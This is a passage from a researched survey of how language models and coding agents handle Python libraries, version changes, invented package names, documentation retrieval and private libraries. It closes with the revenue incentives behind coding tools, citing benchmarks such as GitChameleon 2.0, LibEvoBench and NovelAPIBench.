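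| Score | Shapely program | GDAL program |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | 30.00 | 100.00 |
| Maintainability | 49.13 | 86.40 |
| Overall | 48.83 | 90.28 |

The GDAL program's overall score is 84.89% higher, the source of the "up to 84%" in the paper's abstract. When the researchers repeated the same prompts, GDAL still did better, but by at most 20.21%.

The Shapely program could not run because it had an extra "])" on line 34, a basic Python error unrelated to knowledge of Shapely. The program also left out part of the task and imported two libraries it never used. GPT-4o made syntax errors in 250 of its 4,250 programs, and a coding agent would usually fix such an error as soon as it tried to run the code.

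The task also suits GDAL much better than Shapely. GDAL can read map files and convert coordinates by itself, while Shapely works on shapes already in memory and needs other libraries for both steps. GPT-4o had judged the task suitable for every competing library, so its check seems to have been too lenient.

### How large the differences really are

Zhang and colleagues compared 188 pairs of competing libraries using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. They counted a difference as significant if *d* reached 0.5. At that level, a random program using the higher-scoring library would outscore a random program using the other about 64% of the time. Across all six models, 11.17% of comparisons met this standard. The share ranged from 8.5% (16 pairs) for Qwen3-Coder-Plus to 14.9% (28 pairs) for GPT-4o.

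Some of these differences are probably noise, because each model wrote only 25 programs per library. If two libraries were equal and the 25 scores were independent, *d* would still reach 0.5 in about 8% of pairs, or roughly 15 of the 188. Chance may produce fewer than that, since both libraries in a pair had the same five tasks, but 16 pairs is not clearly above chance.

There is better evidence that some differences are real. The same library won with all six models in 26 pairs, while the winner varied by model in the other 86%. If each winner were decided by a coin toss, only about six pairs would have the same winner with all six models.

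The researchers also examined the 814 programs with unusually low scores. Two experts with at least five years of Python experience sorted the faults into eight patterns. A program could have several patterns, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Failure pattern | Share of the 814 programs |
|---|---|
| Incorrect functionality | 53% |
| No handling of unusual inputs | 41% |
| Syntax error | 34% |
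| Inefficient implementation | 33% |
| Missing comments | 22% |
| Incorrect use of the library | 16% |
| Missing or unused imports | 15% |
| Other, such as too many demonstration inputs | 5% |

Only 16% of the worst programs used the library incorrectly, for example by calling a function that does not exist. Most of the other faults could occur with any library, so a low score for a library often had little to do with how well the model could use that library. However, the experts who labeled the programs could see o1-mini's scores and explanations while they worked, so their labels are not an independent check on o1-mini.

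#### Does popularity explain the gaps?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a library's popularity is an unreliable guide to how well models use it, even though models may have seen more code that uses popular libraries. The library with more GitHub stars had the higher score in only 57.4% of pairs, barely better than chance. DVC, a tool for managing data, has over twice as many stars as the visualization tool TensorBoard, yet its score with GPT-4o was 6.46% lower.

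The amount of training code could still matter. Stars measure interest in a project, not how many public files use it. If many of the score differences are noise, that noise would push the result toward 50% even if popularity had a strong effect. The experts chose recognized alternatives for common tasks, so the study provides little evidence about libraries with a few dozen users. CloudAPIBench, which counted how often each API appeared in public code, found that performance dropped sharply for rare ones.

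#### Can a model judge the code?

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, by asking it whether programs that other models had written for library benchmarks would run. On BigCodeBench programs by Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, o3-mini caught only 11% to 16% of the faulty ones, and around 40% of its warnings were false alarms. On DS-1000, it caught 43% to 45% of the faulty programs.

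Those results may slightly understate the judge's ability, because some faulty programs run normally and give a wrong answer. O1-mini also had a different task, which was to score programs on several qualities. But a judge that misses most errors can't reliably measure small differences in correctness. It may do worst on rare libraries, where it could mistake an invented function for a real one. The true gap between common and rare libraries may therefore be larger than the gap in scores.

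#### Do better prompts or newer models help?

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of narrowing the gaps between libraries, using 20 pairs of prompts for each model. Telling the model to think step by step changed average scores by less than one point but narrowed the gap by 32% to 41%. Including an example program that used the same library for a different task raised GPT-4o's score by 5.38% and cut Qwen3-Coder-Plus's average gap from 5.96 to 3.28 points. Generating three programs and keeping the one with the highest score improved quality but did not significantly narrow the gaps.

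Half of the pairs were in this experiment because their gaps were large, and unusually large gaps tend to shrink when measured again. That could explain why step-by-step prompting narrowed the gaps without improving the code. But the third method didn't narrow them, so chance may not be the whole explanation. The example program is the most promising method because it gives the model information it may lack about the library.

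The two models from 2024 had more pairs with significant differences (23 for GPT-4o-mini and 28 for GPT-4o) than the four from 2025, which had 16 to 22 each. GPT-4o accounted for 177 of the 279 syntax errors among the worst programs, and Qwen3-Coder-Plus for one. This suggests that the gaps were already shrinking, but six models are too few to establish a trend. The team released its code and data in March 2026 as *AI Coding Proficiency* (2026), so other researchers could repeat the comparison with current models. Running the programs against tests would make the results much more convincing.

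### Invented functions and packages

Models sometimes call library features that don't exist. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found such errors in 8.1% to 40% of responses on DS-1000, BigCodeBench and a third benchmark, ODEX. They tested three older commercial models and three small open ones, and their count includes calls that give a real function the wrong type of data. Tools that check code without running it can find some of these errors with little computation. But Python often determines what kind of object a name refers to only while the program runs, so such tools could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of the errors.

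A model can get an import wrong even when the component it names exists. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 programs written by models including Mistral and DeepSeek. The programs used LangChain and similar frameworks for building AI applications, which change rapidly between versions. 84 of the programs had at least one import error, and there were 228 errors in total. In 93 cases the model looked for a real component in the wrong part of a library, and in only 28 did it import something that had never existed.

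Inventing a whole package is more dangerous. If a model tells a programmer to install a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) made the best-known early measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names against lists from PyPI and npm. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names.

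In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment with the same prompts and five newer models. The models generated 199,840 responses in April 2026, and Churilov checked the names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Invented packages, Python | Invented packages, JavaScript | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
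| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

The large gap between open and commercial models has disappeared in this group. DeepSeek V3.2, which has public weights, did worse than the two Claude models but about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The lowest rate is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier, so models have apparently not become better at recalling package names, even though they have become far better programmers.

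The comparison may even favor the newer models. An earlier version of Churilov's paper reported rates about a quarter higher, partly because it counted some correct code as wrong. For example, programmers install opencv-python but import it as cv2, so checking only import names would flag cv2 even though the package exists. Spracklen and colleagues' figures may include similar false alarms. The old prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them.

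However, none of the five models was the strongest available in late 2026, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning. The error rates also reflect unaided memory, because the models couldn't search a registry or try to install the package, as a coding agent can.

All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of those differ by a single character from a real package. Attackers have so far made little use of such names. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. At least 23 other names the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

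Small models do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval cut the rate to 11.5%. Studies that count only missing packages would treat some suspicious names as correct. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), Raj and Sahu tested models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the suspicious names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

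### Which libraries models choose

A model can avoid inventing names by using only the libraries it knows best. Twist and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *LLMs Love Python*, studied which libraries eight models chose when the prompt did not name one. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave each model 525 BigCodeBench tasks, ran each task three times, and told the model to use an external library.

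All eight models most often chose NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. They used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks where the reference solution did not. No model used Polars, the newer alternative to pandas, although it was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast as pandas.

Each model used 32 to 39 libraries, and the reference solutions for the same tasks used 34. The models' range was therefore about normal for this benchmark, although Twist and colleagues consider it a sign of low diversity. Models may use a wider variety of libraries on other questions. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025), six models used 87 libraries between them to answer questions from Stack Overflow, although 36 of those came with Python.

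The models had more freedom when they wrote the first code for five new projects. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, from 2018. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and chose FastAPI slightly more often than Flask. For deep learning, Claude always chose PyTorch, while GPT-4o-mini chose TensorFlow 97% of the time.

These choices don't show that a model can't use the alternatives. Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best libraries for each project. The match between these rankings and the libraries the models used was statistically significant in only 9 of 40 cases. A model may therefore recommend a library without using it in its code.

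To find out whether a model can use Polars, researchers would have to ask for Polars by name and run the resulting programs against tests, then do the same with pandas. Zhang and colleagues named the library in their prompts, so their study comes closer to testing ability, though its scoring is weak.

A programmer can override a model's preference by naming the library in the prompt, but that won't help if the model doesn't know the library's functions. A preference can also be sensible, because a model that makes fewer mistakes with pandas will write better programs if it chooses pandas. These preferences mainly hurt newer libraries, which may struggle to attract users if models rarely suggest them. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence that coding agents use more varied libraries when they work in existing projects.

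## Can models use new versions and libraries they have never seen?

Models writing code from memory make more mistakes when a library, or the version a user has installed, is newer than most of the code they learned from. In a test from June 2026, even the best models scored about six points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had stayed the same. Coding agents can make up for much of this by reading the right documentation, but some don't open it unless told to.

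### Why models mix up versions

Public code includes programs written for every release of a library, and training mixes them together. Suppose 90% of the files that call some function use a parameter's old name and 10% use its new one. If nothing else in a file hints at the version, a well-trained model will give the old name a probability of about 90%. If the model always writes the most probable name, it will use the old one in every such file.

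Stating the version in the prompt helps only if the model has learned which names belong to which version, and most program files don't contain that information. Python projects usually list the library versions they use in a separate file, often requirements.txt. For example, the line "seaborn==0.13.0" means the project uses exactly version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a library for statistical charts. The code that calls seaborn is in other files, which the model may have seen at a different point in training.

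Always writing for the latest version doesn't solve the problem either. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) collected about 70,000 requirements files from GitHub and found that many projects used versions well behind the newest. Large projects rarely upgrade because doing so can break other code. The paper describes a library call as anachronistic if it would be correct in another version but not in the one the project uses.

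Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, give an example. GPT-4o-mini had to draw a violin plot, which shows the spread of a set of values, with seaborn 0.13.0. The instructions asked for a bandwidth (the amount of smoothing) scaled to 1.5. The first call below is the model's, and the second follows the newer rules:

```python
# Before: GPT-4o-mini's answer
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)

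# After: a call that suits version 0.13.0
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
```

The first call failed a test because version 0.13.0 had deprecated bw in favor of two new parameters, bw_method and bw_adjust. Deprecating a feature means discouraging its use, usually before removing it. Deprecated code often keeps running for a release or two with only a warning, so programmers may not notice until a later upgrade breaks their program.

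### Choosing between familiar versions

GitChameleon 2.0 is a benchmark of 328 Python problems about changes like this one in 26 libraries. Each prompt includes the library version, and the tests run with that version installed. The releases date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen code for them during training, and the difficulty is choosing the right version from several familiar ones.

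The strongest models solved about half of the problems on their first attempt. OpenAI's o1 led with 51.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.0%), GPT-4o (49.1%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (48.8%) and GPT-4.1 (48.5%). Smaller models did worse, with GPT-4o-mini at 37.2%. Models did worst on problems involving new features, solving only 25% to 50% of them.

Models' scores on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench poorly predicted their scores on GitChameleon 2.0. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.21, compared with 0.55 between GitChameleon 2.0 and SWE-bench. Misra and colleagues did not test any human programmers. A programmer without documentation might do no better than the models, because few people would remember which release of seaborn changed a parameter.

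### What newer models remember

All of those models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. LibEvoBench tests 13 models, including some from 2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has about 124,000 questions on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and the scientific computing library SciPy. Models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, and list a function's parameters. They could not use tools or reason before answering.

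Cipollone and colleagues divided the functions into stable ones, which are the same in every version covered, and evolving ones, which a release added, removed or changed. Their Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS) combines the two:

*B* = 2*SE* / (*S* + *E*)

SEUS = average of (*B* − 0.5*V* − 0.5*A*)

*S* is a model's score on stable functions and *E* is its score on evolving ones. *B* is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both scores are high. A model with 100 on stable functions and 0 on evolving ones would have a *B* of 0, though its ordinary average would be 50. *V* is the standard deviation of *E* across versions, so it penalizes a model that scores much higher on some releases than on others. *A* is the rate of anachronistic errors. The researchers calculate the expression in brackets for each library and task, then average the results.

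GPT-5.4, for example, scored 92.0 on stable functions and 86.4 on evolving ones, which gives a *B* of 89.1. Its two penalties, of 2.0 and 1.0 points, reduce that to about 86. The table shows the two best models and the leading model from each of the other developers.

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
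| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 67.9 |

Cipollone and colleagues attribute the gap to how developers train models, not to a lack of ability. Every model family had the gap, and scores on evolving functions were lower for more recent releases. Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but their scores fell just as quickly.

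The gap between models' knowledge of stable and evolving library functions has shrunk much between generations. When asked to name PyTorch functions from descriptions, GPT-5.1 got 83.6% of the stable ones and 54.8% of the evolving ones. GPT-5.4 got 92.4% and 86.1%, which cut the gap from 29 points to 6. But progress has been uneven. GPT-5.5 scored 99.0 on recalling the parameters of stable SciPy functions and 80.1 on evolving ones.

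Part of the gap may come from a shortage of example code rather than from models mixing up versions. The evolving group includes functions that recent releases added, and less public code uses them. Models would do worse on these functions for the same reason they do worse on rare libraries.

Stating the library version made almost no difference. On calls to evolving PyTorch functions, GPT-5.5's score rose from 89.0% to 90.4%, which is within the margin of error. Adding a description of the missing function raised scores by 10 to 20 points across all the models, but this is weak evidence that documentation fixes version errors. The model mainly learns from the description what the programmer intended to do next, which may not be clear from the unfinished code. The paper's abstract nevertheless treats the gain as a benefit of documentation.

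When models chose the wrong function, they usually picked a different existing function or invented one, and rarely picked one from another version. Parameters from another version were more common. For PyTorch functions whose parameters had changed, 6.3% of the parameters GPT-5.5 listed belonged to another version, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.1.

### Looking things up

The main reply to these results is that an agent doesn't have to remember what it can look up. Human experts also check the documentation for functions they seldom use. An agent with access to the project can work as follows:

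1. It finds the installed version by reading the requirements file or running a command such as "pip show seaborn".
2. It opens the documentation for that version, or the library's source code on the same computer. The installed source code can't be out of date, because it is the code that will run.
3. It writes the program.
4. It runs the program or its tests.
5. It reads any error message, repairs the code and runs it again.

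The first step does little by itself, as LibEvoBench found, but an agent needs the version number to find the right documentation. GitChameleon 2.0 measured retrieval and repair separately:

| Model | First attempt, no help | With retrieved documentation | After repair, no documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
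| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

Documentation added 6 to 10 points for these models. The search system found only about half of the relevant pages, so better retrieval would probably have helped more. Repair added 11 to 34 points across all the models tested, and weaker models tended to gain the most. GPT-4.1-nano rose from 33.8% to 67.7%, higher than the much larger GPT-4.1.

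The repair scores may be somewhat inflated. Models saw the error from a visible test before their repairs were scored on separate hidden tests. In the seaborn example, the error message includes both of the correct parameter names, so a model that sees it hardly needs documentation. Some repairs passed only the visible test. After repair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 75.9% of the visible tests but 65.9% of the hidden ones.

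Misra and colleagues also tested agents that could search the web, with and without a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). Adding the sandbox raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 41.7% to 55.3% when it searched with DuckDuckGo. Without a sandbox, GPT-4o scored between 23.9% and 33.5% depending on the search service, below the 49.1% it reached with no tools. Web search can evidently lower scores when an agent can't check what it finds. Claude Code, which could use both the internet and the command line, scored 48.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same as the model scored without tools.

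Cipollone and colleagues raise a more basic objection to relying on lookup. Even an agent writes most calls from memory and consults documentation only when it notices that it doesn't know something. An outdated call that still runs produces no error, so the agent never learns that it should have checked. In their tests, longer reasoning raised the scores of three models, but the gap between scores on stable and evolving functions still widened toward newer releases.

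#### Getting agents to read the documentation

Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, encountered the same problem with coding agents. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes tests on features that were new in Next.js 16 and missing from the models' training data. Vercel first supplied the documentation as a skill, a package of instructions and files that an agent can choose to open. In 56% of cases, the agent never opened the skill.

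| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation as an optional skill | 53% |
| The same skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

AGENTS.md is a text file in the project that the agent receives at every step. Vercel used it to list the documentation files, in only 8 kilobytes, and to tell the agent to prefer those files to what it remembered. The agent no longer had to judge whether documentation existed or might be useful.

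The wording of the instruction to use the skill also mattered. In one task, agents that had to open the documentation first wrote the page correctly but left out a necessary change to the project's settings. Agents that explored the project first got both right.

This was a small test of the company's own product, apparently with 19 tasks, since all the pass rates fit that number (10 out of 19 is 53%, and 15 out of 19 is 79%). Even after 19 successes out of 19, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. The result still shows that agents could use features they had never seen in training.

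Vercel has since built this arrangement into Next.js. Versions from 16.2 onward include the framework's documentation, so the text always matches the installed version. In version 16.3, Next.js also adds a note to AGENTS.md, under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know", with an instruction for agents to read the relevant guide.

Google had a similar experience with its own models. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) gave Gemini models 117 requests for code that uses the Gemini API. Google had replaced its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries it provides for using the API, and an answer failed if it used an old one. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8%. With a skill that described the current SDKs and linked to the documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini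 API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*.

The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less from the skill, so using documentation well seems to depend on the model's general ability. But the test checked only whether a program used the current SDK, so a program could pass without working. Reading documentation also takes extra time and tokens, although Google reports that combining the skill with live documentation used 63% fewer tokens per correct answer than plain prompting.

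### When documentation contradicts memory

A model may not follow the right information even when it is given it. If the prompt describes a function's new parameters but the model saw thousands of calls with the old ones in training, the prompt and the training favor different next tokens. Researchers call this context-memory conflict, where context is the text the model is given and memory is what it learned in training.

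*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the conflict using 270 real updates to eight Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. All the updates came out after December 2023, later than the training data of the 11 models tested. The models were three sizes each of DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama, four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and GPT-4o mini.

Each model had to write a short program demonstrating the update. In one condition, the prompt only briefly described the update, for example that SciPy had removed its histogram function and programmers should use NumPy's. In the other, it also included the full documentation, with parameters and usage notes. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to check whether each program contained any attempt to follow the update. They then ran the programs that did, with the right version of the library installed.

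| | Description only | With full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that tried to follow the update | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Share of those that ran | 42.55% | 66.36% |
| Share of all programs that did both (approximate) | 32% | 62% |

The last row multiplies the other two. The paper's abstract gives 42.55% as the share of generated code that could run, but that figure excludes programs that ignored the update. If those programs count as failures, the success rate without documentation was roughly a third. Structured documentation nearly doubled it. Some of the programs that ran may still have given wrong answers.

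With documentation, 77% of the programs ran when a model had to replace a deprecated function with a recommended alternative, 64% ran when the function was entirely new, and 58% ran when an existing function had changed. The low rate for changed functions fits the idea of conflict, because the model has to use a familiar name in a new way. But conflict can't explain every failure, since more than a third of the programs failed with entirely new functions, where the model had no earlier usage to override.

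Asking the models to reason first and then check their answers against the documentation raised the share of programs that ran from 66% to about 74%. About four-fifths of the gain came from the check. The models did this without running any code, so an agent that sees real error messages should be able to fix more. Among the programs that still failed to run, the most common fault was a wrong parameter (26.6%).

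These models are very old for late 2026, and ten of the eleven have 34 billion parameters or fewer (OpenAI has not published GPT-4o mini's size). Ashik and colleagues needed models with early training cutoffs so that none could have seen the updates. Their results show that the conflict exists, but the models are too old for the percentages to indicate how often it affects current agents.

### Which information helps most

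Documentation can include parameter lists, explanations, source code and examples. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared these by giving models one kind of information at a time. They generated tasks that required functions added or changed in 21 Python libraries after December 2023. They tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, plus R1-Distill-Qwen, Seed-Coder and OpenCoder. For each model, they kept only the tasks it failed in all three attempts without help.

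The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 1,670 tasks.

| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| An explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| The function's name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Its source code | 50.0% |
| Examples of its use | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

Examples were the most useful single item for all six models. An example shows the function's name, the import it needs and the form of its arguments. The explanation alone was nearly useless, probably because describing what a function does doesn't supply the name needed to call it.

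Parameter lists helped more when a library had changed an existing function than when it had added a new one. Adding the list to the examples raised success from 61.2% to 71.4% for changed functions, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new ones. The list always includes an optional parameter's new name, which an example may leave out.

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into six categories:

| Category | What went wrong |
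|---|---|
| Selection | The model called a different or nonexistent function, or wrote its own substitute |
| Import | It chose the right function but looked for it in the wrong module |
| Syntax | The program was not valid Python |
| Parameter | The call had incorrect arguments |
| Shape or data type | The input had the wrong dimensions or kind of data |
| Logic | The call was acceptable but the code around it was wrong |

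Without help, selection errors occurred in 83.1% of all attempts. Supplying the function's name cut them to 41.9%, and adding its parameters reduced argument errors from 19.4% to 6.6%. The kind of help a model needs therefore depends on the error, since a model that doesn't know a function exists needs its name, but a longer parameter list does little for one that gets the surrounding logic wrong.

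In these tests the researchers supplied information about the right function. When a search system had to find that function among many others, the success rate with all kinds of information fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. The search often missed the right function, but even on 960 tasks where it succeeded, the score was 6.4 points lower than when the information was supplied directly. The search results may have lacked some of the relevant text, or the other functions in them may have distracted the model.

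Training improved the model's use of documentation much more than its performance without documentation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder further on some of the functions and tested it on others. Its success rate rose from 71.3% to 85.3% with full information in the prompt, but stayed below 3% without that information. A developer could therefore train a model to use documentation better in general, which would also help with libraries that nobody has written yet.

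### Private libraries

Many companies have in-house libraries that never enter public training data, however often developers release new models. Outsiders usually can't test these, so researchers use obscure or recent public libraries as stand-ins. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) chose two libraries released in 2024. They wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx, which does calculations on arrays, and 187 for numba-cuda, which runs Python code on graphics chips.

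They then gave models the specifications of exactly the functions each task required, which ruled out search errors. *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with other models.

| Model | ndonnx, no documentation | ndonnx, with documentation | numba-cuda, no documentation | numba-cuda, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2% | 37.9% | 30.0% | 39.0% |
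| Qwen3-32B | 24.3% | 51.5% | 52.9% | 53.5% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 34.9% | 56.2% | 52.4% | 56.7% |

Even with perfect retrieval, every score stayed below 60%. Models could solve some tasks without documentation because they wrote the calculation themselves or already knew similar libraries. That helps explain why documentation added so little for numba-cuda, where general knowledge of programming graphics chips helps a lot.

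Many of the failures were simple. One model used Python's len function to measure an ndonnx array, which the library doesn't support. Another passed one argument to a function that required three. Both mistakes stop the program with a clear error message, but choosing the wrong method is harder to detect. One program that should have scaled rows of numbers by their mean used their sum instead, and only a test of the result revealed it.

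Li and colleagues built a system that learns from running code. After each task, it stores working examples and notes on mistakes, covering single functions, combinations of functions and whole tasks. It adds the relevant notes to later prompts. This raised scores by an average of 18.41 points over documentation retrieval alone, without changing the model's weights. A company could keep such notes for its own library and reuse them when it switches to a new model.

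The other approach is to train the model on the library. Real code for a private library is scarce, so Zhang and colleagues had models generate practice tasks and solutions from its documentation. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for 200 examples, 46% contained errors that appeared as soon as the code ran. So they discarded examples that failed checks of syntax, execution and function, and built harder tasks from the rest. Training on the resulting data raised pass rates by 13.53 to 31.66 points. A company using this approach would need access to the model's weights and would have to repeat the training after major changes to the library.

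Real private libraries may be harder than these stand-ins, because their documentation is often incomplete. But a company usually has many programs that already call its library, and an agent can search them for examples, which helped most in NovelAPIBench. A private programming language is harder, because the model doesn't know its grammar either, as the results for Gleam and MoonBit showed.

### How old a model's knowledge is

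Public libraries become less of a problem as developers release models with more recent training data. GPT-4o mini had a cutoff of October 2023 and came out in July 2024, about nine months later. Claude Fable 5 had a cutoff of January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and the programmer Willison (2026) dates its release to 9 June, a little over four months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September, about two months later.

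At PyPI's 2025 rate of about 350 new projects a day, about 22,000 Python packages appeared during those two months. Few will ever have many users. Major libraries seldom change much in that time, so when Fable 5.1 was released, its training data probably included at least some code for the current version of most of them.

By early December 2026, the model's knowledge was five months old. Anthropic will keep the model available until at least September 2027, when its knowledge will be more than fourteen months old. Many users switch to a newer model sooner, but some companies stay with one model for a long time because they have tested their software with it.

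A recent cutoff also doesn't mean equal knowledge of everything before it. When a library releases a new version, public code still uses the old one, and projects take months or years to upgrade. If a model is trained a month after the release, its training data will include the announcement and perhaps the documentation, but few programs that use the new version. Cipollone and colleagues found that closeness to the models' cutoffs did not explain the decline on newer releases.

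Recent code can be harder even for agents that can run it. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) asks agents to write new tests for Java projects or to update old tests after the code changes. The strongest of four agents completed 77.5% of the writing tasks and 74.6% of the updating tasks, but scores were materially lower on the most recent changes. The agents may have been less familiar with the new code or may have memorized some of the older answers.

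## Do commercial incentives close the gaps or widen them?

AI companies could narrow many of the gaps between languages and libraries by paying to close them. They could hire specialists to write code in rare languages, build practice tasks for neglected libraries and train again after every major release. The argument that they will do so has three premises:

1. Programming is one of the most valuable things a model can do.
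2. A computer can check much of the work automatically, which makes programming a good subject for training.
3. AI companies will therefore pay to fill whatever gaps remain.

The first premise is well supported, and the second is true for much of programming but not all. The third is doubtful for tools with few users, unless those users are rich. The opposite argument is that the same pressures make popular tools more dominant and leave new ones with little public code.

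### What coding earns

Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Its quarterly revenue rose from $376 million in early 2025 to $11.6 billion by the spring of 2026, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on the filing. Parekh credits the growth to Claude Code and to Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work.

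Claude Code alone accounts for roughly a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. In February 2026 it was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year, or 18% of the company's $14 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By 27 July it had reached $14.35 billion, according to estimates by the tracking firm TickerTrends in DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on Claude Code's rivalry with OpenAI's Codex. 虎嗅网's version of the article, *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), puts Anthropic's total at about $65 billion at the end of July, which makes Claude Code's share 22%.

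Coding's actual share is probably larger, because other companies build coding tools on Anthropic's models and pay for them separately. Usage-based charges made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese analysis of the prospectus. Coding agents use far more tokens than chats do, so usage-based pricing rewards a company for being good at code.

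Spending per user points the same way. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employers on the Claude Enterprise plan spend an average of less than $75 a month on each user who doesn't use Claude Code. The top 5% of Claude Code users spend about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. This exaggerates the difference because it compares the heaviest users of one product with the average user of the others. The summary at the top of the 华尔街见闻 article applies the factor of 20 to everyone who uses Claude Code, which the figures don't support.

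OpenAI mostly reports user counts, which have become harder to interpret. In June 2026 Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, about 20% of them knowledge workers other than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By August the figure was 20 million, but OpenAI's July milestones had combined users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. Inside OpenAI, 98% of employees used Codex agents by June, and use by non-developers had grown 137-fold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that all of those numbers come from OpenAI.

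Competition strengthens the incentive. TickerTrends estimates that Claude Code grew by 5.2% and Codex by 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI was promoting Codex in November to win business customers from Anthropic, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter. The first premise therefore has data behind it, but none of these figures separates one language or library from another, so we can't tell from them how much a company would gain by improving at R or at a little-known chemistry package.

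### From a repository to a reward

DoNews gives a reason why programmers adopted agents before other office workers did. They already had clear tasks, a codebase and test results, so they could easily tell whether the agent had finished the job. The same features make programming suitable for reinforcement learning. A typical training task comes from a public project's history:

1. Engineers choose a repository with a good test suite and build it inside a container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the right version of everything the project needs.
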